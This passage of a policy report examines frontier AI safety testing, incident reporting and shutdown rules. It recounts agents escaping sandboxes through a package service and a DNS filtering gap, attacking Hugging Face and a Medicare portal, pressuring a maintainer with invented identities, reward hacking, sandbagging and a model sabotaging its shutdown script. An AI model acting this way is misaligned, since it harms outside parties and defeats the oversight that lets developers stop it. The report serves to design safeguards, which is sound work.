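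The evaluators then choose tasks that match those steps. Multiple-choice questions about network security are cheap but mostly test knowledge. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. Realistic tests cost more. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues put the cost of evaluating several agents on one benchmark, ExploitBench, at tens of thousands of dollars, not counting the engineers' time.

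Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A model may be able to do a task it refuses, so they ask the developer for a version without refusals or classifiers. They give it hacking tools, try different instructions, allow several attempts, and may fine-tune it on similar tasks. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, notes that results are hard to interpret because such techniques affect performance after the main training. A real attacker could spend months finding the best set-up, far longer than the week an evaluator may have.

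A score of 40 per cent means little by itself, so evaluators also need a human baseline. They might give the same range to professional security testers and record how far each gets in a day. If the threshold concerns help to novices, as OpenAI's does for biology, it is better to compare novices randomly assigned to use the model with novices assigned only a search engine. Such trials can produce unexpected results. Chen and colleagues cite one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in which software developers took longer with AI tools than without them. METR used tools from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to current models, but it shows why evaluators can't simply infer what people will achieve with a tool from how the tool performs alone.

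Finally, the evaluators need a pass mark, preferably before they see the results. For the hospital, the pass mark might be that the model never takes over the simulated network in 50 runs. Taking it over even once proves that the model has the ability, but 50 failed attempts may only mean that the evaluators used poor tools or stopped too soon. A developer that wants to rule out a danger therefore has to show that it tried about as hard as an attacker would.

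OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which claim a test addresses: whether a model can do something, how well a safeguard resists attack, or how several models compare under equal conditions. Readers can easily confuse the first two. If a model with its safeguards on fails to attack a hospital, the result is evidence about the safeguards rather than the model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body, recommends testing ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse, since a model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it.

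### Why two laboratories get different results

Imagine a model that has a 15 per cent chance of solving each task in a set every time it tries. Laboratory A allows one attempt per task and reports a score of about 15 per cent. Laboratory B allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.85^10 = 0.80

B therefore reports about 80 per cent. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the model is below it in A's test and well above it in B's, though neither laboratory has made a mistake. B's figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, while A's may be more relevant if the first failure would alert the victim.

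Other differences are harder to spot. One team may test an early version of the model and the other the finished product with its classifiers on. The teams may allow different amounts of computing time, or one may use people to mark the answers and the other an AI model. Some of the questions may have been in the training data. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that the evaluation software can itself introduce failures that nobody notices.

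A model can also earn marks without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. An evaluator who looked only at the final score could have mistaken the cheating for a legitimate solution, although the cheating was itself alarming evidence of the agents' ability.

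In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how they measured it and why the method suits the purpose. That would help a reader understand why A reported 15 per cent and B reported 80, but it wouldn't settle which figure to compare with the threshold. A common standard would have to fix the number of attempts and the other important settings, or require results for several settings.

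### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have tried running the same tests in three joint exercises held by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The first was a pilot in November 2024, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its ability to work in several languages, and on whether it invented facts when asked to answer from a given text.

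Singapore's institute led the second exercise, in February 2025. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and both an AI model and human reviewers marked the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI marker both varied by language and type of harm. The participants concluded that they needed clearer instructions for the human reviewers and translations that fit the local culture.

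In the third exercise, in July 2025, the participants tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The participants used public benchmarks and both open and closed models, and focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on the models' scores.

These exercises are of fairly little help in applying a capability threshold, because none was designed to determine whether a model was too dangerous to release. The language results are more useful, especially for human rights. If a safeguard worked in English but failed in Telugu, it would pass an English-only test, and Telugu speakers would lack the protection the developer had promised.

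### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes an evaluation that went wrong in July. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

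Ten out of 122 is 8.2 per cent. But another 122 runs would probably have given a slightly different figure, so an evaluator should also report a range. A common way to calculate it is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.082), n is the number of runs (122) and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. If an evaluator repeated all 122 runs many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

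The calculation assumes that the runs were alike and independent, but they were neither. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and, going by AISI's counts, 9 of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, a rate of 21 per cent with an interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 such run in 35, or 3 per cent, with an interval of 0.5 to 14.5 per cent. The overall figure of 8.2 per cent therefore describes neither model well and mostly reflects how often AISI ran each one.

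The runs also influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the permitted scope. Even the wide interval for Mythos 5 is therefore probably too narrow.

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them, but their failure rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. If the chance of a failure in each run is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so rates up to that level are still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the rate could have been as high as about 2.5 per cent.

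A model can meet a pass mark of "no failures in 20 runs" and still have a failure rate of around 15 per cent. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

The pass mark must also specify whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the upper end of its interval. If the limit were 10 per cent, AISI's overall result would pass on the estimate of 8.2 per cent but fail on the upper end. For a serious danger, it makes more sense to use the upper end, so that a developer can't pass by running too few tests.

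A developer could also repeat a test until the model passes and publish only that result. A model that fails in 2 per cent of runs has about a 13 per cent chance of passing 100 runs in a row. If the developer repeated the 100-run test up to ten times, it would have a 76 per cent chance of getting a clean result. A standard should therefore require developers to announce the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

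AISI is also restricting internet access in its cyber ranges, adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough. AISI's testing let some dangerous behaviour reach the public internet, which is a good reason to make a safety standard apply to evaluators as well as developers.

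### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell the two apart. Tests often contain clues, such as a company with an implausible name, an unusually tidy set of files, or a puzzle that resembles published benchmarks. A model that notices them could fail on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules that it would otherwise break. Astra could sandbag when told to.

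Tests can also overstate harmful behaviour, because an agent that mistakes its surroundings for a fictional exercise may do things it would avoid if it recognised the victims as real. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and described the evidence so far as mixed. Its results could therefore overstate or understate how often the same models would behave this way in ordinary work.

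Running more tests does not solve this, because 3,000 runs of a recognisable test only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Evaluators can make the tests more realistic, fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, or study its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Most of these methods need far more access than a chat window provides. Even without deliberate deception, results may not apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, thinks it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

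### How far outsiders can look

Outside checks range from reading a company's own report to examining its conduct.

| Form of check | What outsiders work with | What they can find out | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's self-report | A published document | What the developer claims, and some of its reasons | Tests that it left out or ran badly |
| Short tests through an interface | Prompts and answers, for days or weeks | Some dangerous abilities and obvious holes in the safeguards | Abilities that take more effort to draw out |
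| Deep access to the model | Versions without refusals, fine-tuning, internal activity, technical documents | A much better estimate of full ability | How staff use the model inside the company |
| Embedded evaluators | A desk, internal systems, staff, models still in training | Problems that appear during development, and how the company responds | Whatever the company keeps off limits |
| Audit of conduct | Logs, decisions and interviews, compared with a written standard | Whether the company did what it promised | Dangers that the standard does not mention |

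Most external testing has been fairly shallow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often receive limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, but they point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. A developer could plausibly call access appropriate whether it gave evaluators the model's weights or only a login for the public product.

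An audit of a developer's conduct can check whether it followed its own rules, which tests of its models cannot show. More cyber tests on Astra would not have shown whether OpenAI kept to its own rule on safeguards, but an auditor with the internal drafts and dates might have found out. However, a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model because its procedures were poor. AISI considers evaluation science too immature for outside testers to certify that a system is safe. At this stage, it thinks outside testers are more useful for giving a snapshot of a model's abilities and weaknesses, and for encouraging companies to do better.

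### What the evaluators asked for

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and evaluators, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published their terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They made five demands:

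1. Evaluators should have full editorial control. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact reports only to protect certain interests, such as security and trade secrets, and only through a process with a time limit.
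4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except where it would expose sensitive data about customers or other third parties.

In October, researchers at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, issued a second letter, "Trust Needs Evidence: Principles for Independent AI Evaluation". Its 141 signatories included people from companies and governments. This second letter calls for shared standards so that results can be compared internationally, according to Pielemeier (2026) in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*. The evaluators' letter also asks governments or standards bodies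 to codify and enforce its conditions, so both groups see the companies' promises as a start.

The two letters mainly address how outsiders should evaluate AI, and leave fairly open whose problems those outsiders should look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Pielemeier found relatively little overlap between the signatories of these letters and those of a separate appeal for human rights in AI governance. An embedded team of only alignment researchers would be unlikely to notice a welfare office misusing the company's model.

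### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the evaluators published their letter. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators. As Tom's Guide points out, the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, which is in tension with the letter's first demand.

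Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a much stronger agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

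Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. The letter also makes an exception for customer data, but withholding the models' design appears to go further than it allows. Other partners get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, although Anthropic may expand the nonprofit's rights later.

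Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for the state and can often demand documents, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI took until November. It had published its own wishes for assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports. This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but without a deadline it could also keep a finding secret until after a release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes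 their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

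These investigations are useful, and OpenAI is giving assessors access to some of its source code, training data and unfinished models. But the terms are narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will work inside the company for four months, and that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks.

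Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

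*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems fair. The restriction on staff conversations is especially hard to reconcile with "employee-level" access, since an employee can ask a colleague what has gone wrong without first contacting the company's representatives.

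An earlier dispute makes the restriction look worse. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders lack the evidence to decide who is right. But Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and whatever the evaluators' contract permits, they will learn less from frightened staff.

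### Who pays and appoints the evaluators

Companies currently choose the evaluators who assess them. This is practical because a developer has to vet anyone who will see its most sensitive systems, and it often knows which outsiders are competent. Without voluntary agreements, METR would not be working inside Anthropic. But an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if the company doesn't pay it.

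Financial ties between assessors and developers make the problem worse. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on a single company. Some assessors may also hold shares in the company or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing, which finds that such incentives systematically bias results in favour of management. Their best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

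They also describe a more encouraging precedent, in which more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Industry can therefore pay for serious inspection if no single company controls the inspector. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the evaluators, a company could not punish a critical team by hiring another next time.

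A government institute is another solution. AISI doesn't depend on fees from the companies, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs their cooperation to test unreleased models or turn off classifiers. The law would still have to address access. California has begun to legislate in this area, on standards for evaluators and a registry of them.

### Leaks and the shortage of qualified people

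Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an evaluator with full access to several companies could carry one company's methods to another, deliberately or by accident. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' design for this reason, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The equal access to systems and data proposed in the letter would increase the risk of leaks, because a spy or thief would have more people to target.

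A trade secret may also be evidence. For instance, details of how a company trained a model could explain why the model hides its reasoning. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that disagreements over such information were a sticking point in the talks. METR's right to challenge redactions publicly is a decent compromise, but readers would still have to decide whom to believe. A standard could send such disputes to a regulator or another vetted referee who can read the redacted passages.

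Evaluators also need to keep some information private from developers. If a developer can see the test questions, it can train the next model on them, either intentionally or because its systems automatically collect users' prompts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it's also hard to trust evaluators' independence or results when they lack adequate privacy from the company. An embedded team that uses the company's laptops and network should therefore have some way to keep its tests and notes private from the company.

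The shortage of people may be harder to fix than the lack of money or the secrecy. Most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to Fortune (2026). Mother Jones reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the attack on Hugging Face and spent only six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

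METR now has a team inside Anthropic, is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and is about to assess OpenAI's largest training run. AISI also wants it to review the July test. Even if METR is very good, this makes a lot of the world's independent scrutiny depend on one nonprofit, and there may be few qualified people left to notice its mistakes. If a standard immediately required embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, some posts would probably stay empty or go to people who had recently left the companies being examined.

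## Reporting incidents and shutting systems down

Even a good team of evaluators will miss some dangers, so a safety standard also has to cover what a developer does when something goes wrong. The developer must warn the people who can limit the damage and be able to stop the model, and OpenAI had trouble with both in 2026.

### What developers must report

The EU, California and New York have each written a reporting rule for frontier developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which governments can choose to adopt.

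The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these models, allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

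California's law, SB 53, uses the narrower term "critical safety incident", and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition but a much shorter reporting deadline, which the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026.

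| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest, from when the developer learns that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
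| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with the weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
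| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours from deciding that an incident has happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it; 24 hours for imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority |
| OECD common reporting framework | Harm to people, human rights, infrastructure, property or the environment; also hazards, which could plausibly lead to such harm | None | Whoever runs the scheme that uses it |

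Both American laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If an unsupervised agent attacked a hospital chain's computers and caused $300 million in damage without hurting a patient, neither law would normally require a report, but the EU Code would require the developer to report it within five days.

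Only the EU and OECD definitions include harm to human rights. The Code would probably not cover the welfare office's fraud-flagging model, but the AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems could. The European Commission's draft guidance on that duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to match the OECD framework wherever possible.

### Near misses and internal tests

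The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers include data on near misses in their reports on serious incidents and do not have to report them separately. In California and New York, the clause on deception is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, which is sensible because evaluators could hardly do their work if they had to file a report every time they provoked it.

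Both states cover models that a developer uses only internally. Their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must submit summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months.

The months before the attack on Hugging Face show why near misses matter. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run got onto the internet on 26 May through Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the company's isolated test machines. Agents also used Artifactory as a message board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' messages were. They had Artifactory rebuilt, then restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had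 a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

If OpenAI had been required to report any agent that reached the internet despite its restrictions, a report would have been due by mid-June even with a 15-day deadline, nearly four weeks before the attack. To write it, someone at OpenAI would have had to find out how the agents were escaping and tell the people in charge, even if a regulator then did nothing with the report.

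The number of incidents makes it difficult to report each one individually. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents exceeded the bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. If a regulator received 30,000 reports a year and spent half an hour on each, it would need about nine full-time employees, and most of the reports might be about agents getting around paywalls. It would be better to require an individual report when an agent defeats a security control and reaches a real outside system, and regular totals for other incidents.

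### Two incidents and four rules

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed personal data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the incident on 23 September.

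The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, which linked the attack to OpenAI's agents the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The table applies each rule's deadline to these dates, treating both events as cybersecurity breaches under the EU Code.

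| Rule | Medicare report due | Hugging Face report due | Did the rule legally apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 16 August | 25 July | Medicare: doubtful. Hugging Face: arguably, because a released model took part. The days come from the voluntary Code; the Act requires a report "without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | 26 August | 4 August | Medicare: almost certainly not. Hugging Face: arguably |
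| New York, RAISE Act | 14 August | 23 July | No, because the law was not yet in force |
| OECD framework | No deadline | No deadline | No, because it is voluntary |

It is unclear whether the AI Act's duties cover the Hugging Face incident, because they apply to models on the European market and an internal research model did most of the damage. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The Act's definition of a serious incident also does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Act prevails if its definitions conflict with the Code. OpenAI could therefore argue that the binding duty applied only if a break-in caused, for instance, serious harm to property.

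The Medicare incident is a weaker case under EU law because the agent took no personal data and the effects were in Australia. If the duty did apply, a 30-day wait would be hard to describe as "without undue delay".

Under California's law, only the clause on deception could apply to either incident, because nobody was injured and there is no sign of a billion dollars in damage. In the Hugging Face incident, the state's attorney general could argue that the agents used hidden channels to defeat OpenAI's controls in a test that was not designed to provoke this. OpenAI could reply that the agents broke through the controls without deceiving anyone. A common definition should avoid this dispute by covering any model that defeats its developer's controls, with or without deception.

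OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack well before any of the deadlines. Its public statement was not a filing with a regulator, though, and California exempts such filings from public records requests. OpenAI was much slower in August, taking 30 days. California's limit is 15 days, the EU Code's is five for a cybersecurity breach, and New York's is three.

All three deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, since a company cannot report an attack it has not noticed. But OpenAI took 54 days to notice the access to the Medicare portal, and none of the deadlines covers that time. A company that monitors its agents less carefully therefore gets longer to report. New York's rule partly addresses this, because a developer that already has the facts cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. A standard could also require developers to search their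 agents' logs at least once a month, which could have revealed the Medicare access by mid-July.

### Who is told, who investigates and what is published

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Under the EU Code, reports go to European authorities. California may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", which could include a foreign government. A common standard should require developers to notify the organisation whose systems were affected and the government of its country, as well as their own regulator. In the Paris Declaration, governments and companies have so far only recognised the value of sharing such information and classifying incidents consistently.

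The OECD framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, so Australian and Californian officials could use it to record the same event in the same terms. That would prevent one incident from being counted twice in international statistics.

The developer does most of the investigating under all of these rules. The EU Code requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That report must explain the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The state offices in California and New York must review the reports they receive, but neither law expressly allows them to enter a company, copy its logs or question its staff. New York's office can write regulations that require more information after an incident.

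Independent investigators have had to rely on invitations, as METR did for its six days at OpenAI. Türk's proposed body would have immediate and full access, and would be more like the agencies that investigate air crashes, which are separate from the regulators that certify the aircraft. Investigators need access quickly because evidence can be lost. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, for example, it also cleared the agents' message board. Because of this risk, the EU Code calls for developers to keep relevant information before an incident occurs. A standard should go further and require them to copy the logs before they repair anything.

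The public will learn little from the filings. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the Californian politicians who receive them may get versions that omit what companies call trade secrets. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Because so few companies are covered, a detailed account would often identify the developer, so officials will probably have to leave out most of the instructive details. It would be better to publish a summary that names the developer once the flaw is fixed, as the software industry often does with security problems.

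### What a shutdown rule must specify

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to stop training and shut down every copy under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. On 18 September 2026, he ordered work on a "kill switch" for rogue frontier models and asked an expert group for recommendations within two months.

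Two days later, OpenAI's own kill switch failed. An agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It could use stored copies of web pages but had no access to the live internet. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it tried to contact other search engines directly, but failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

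OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the automatic shutdown system failed. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which draws on Fortune, reports that engineers had to stop the run by hand.

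A standard should specify who decides whether to stop a training run. It could require developers to designate an on-duty employee who can stop a run without a manager's approval, and to stop the run by default if that employee does not clear a serious alert in time. False alarms would cost money, but a one-hour stop every week would take up only about 0.6 per cent of training time.

The time limit for shutting systems down should be measured in minutes. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, and another gave it a deadline of six minutes. Agents like these may already have moved to other systems if a developer takes two hours to stop them.

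The rule must also cover training and internal use, and companies that signed the Paris Declaration promised shutdown mechanisms for both. An agent may have left code on other computers or passed passwords to other agents, so a shutdown must do more than end one process. The developer should cancel its agents' credentials, check the outside systems they reached and decide whether related models are also unsafe. On 20 September, OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

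Developers then need to test the mechanism, preferably in unannounced drills with capable agents that still have work to finish. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. As with safety tests, a short run of successful drills is only weak evidence that the mechanism is reliable. Two separate mechanisms are much safer if they fail independently, because two that each fail once in ten attempts would fail together only once in a hundred.

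Two shutdown mechanisms are not independent if both rely on the same alert. When OpenAI investigated further, it found other agents that had used DNS to reach outside services, and its monitoring had not rated every case as seriously as it should have. Some reviews had also counted an attempt to get out as failed only because the agent did not find what it was looking for. In those cases, even a perfect kill switch might never have been triggered. OpenAI has since blocked the route at two independent levels. A standard could likewise require two independent shutdown mechanisms, one that depends on monitoring and another that acts on network traffic alone.

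Finally, the rule should say when training may resume. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes a report in which OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI promised to confirm that it had closed the gap and to run more adversarial tests before restarting. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. These are good conditions, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the September pause was the company's second, after its improvements following the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. An independent evaluator should therefore confirm the next repair.

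### Protection for employees who report dangers

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has missed a deadline or ignored an alert. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

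SB 53's whistleblower provisions give strong protection to a small group. They cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists, foreign governments or outside evaluators. They might therefore not help the two former OpenAI employees who say the company dismissed them over their contact with evaluators, even if that account is right.

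Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected breaches of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that developers' reporting duties are legally binding, so an employee who reveals that the company failed to report a critical safety incident is revealing a breach. But an engineer who learned about the Medicare access in August would have had a harder case, because the access probably was not a critical safety incident. A narrow definition of a critical safety incident therefore also weakens whistleblower protection.

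The RAISE Act has no section on protecting employees. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, but the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter considered current protections limited. They asked for a dedicated channel with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets. The AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. A common standard should protect contractors and embedded evaluators as well as employees, and let them contact the regulator of any participating country.

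### Whether compulsory reports discourage candour

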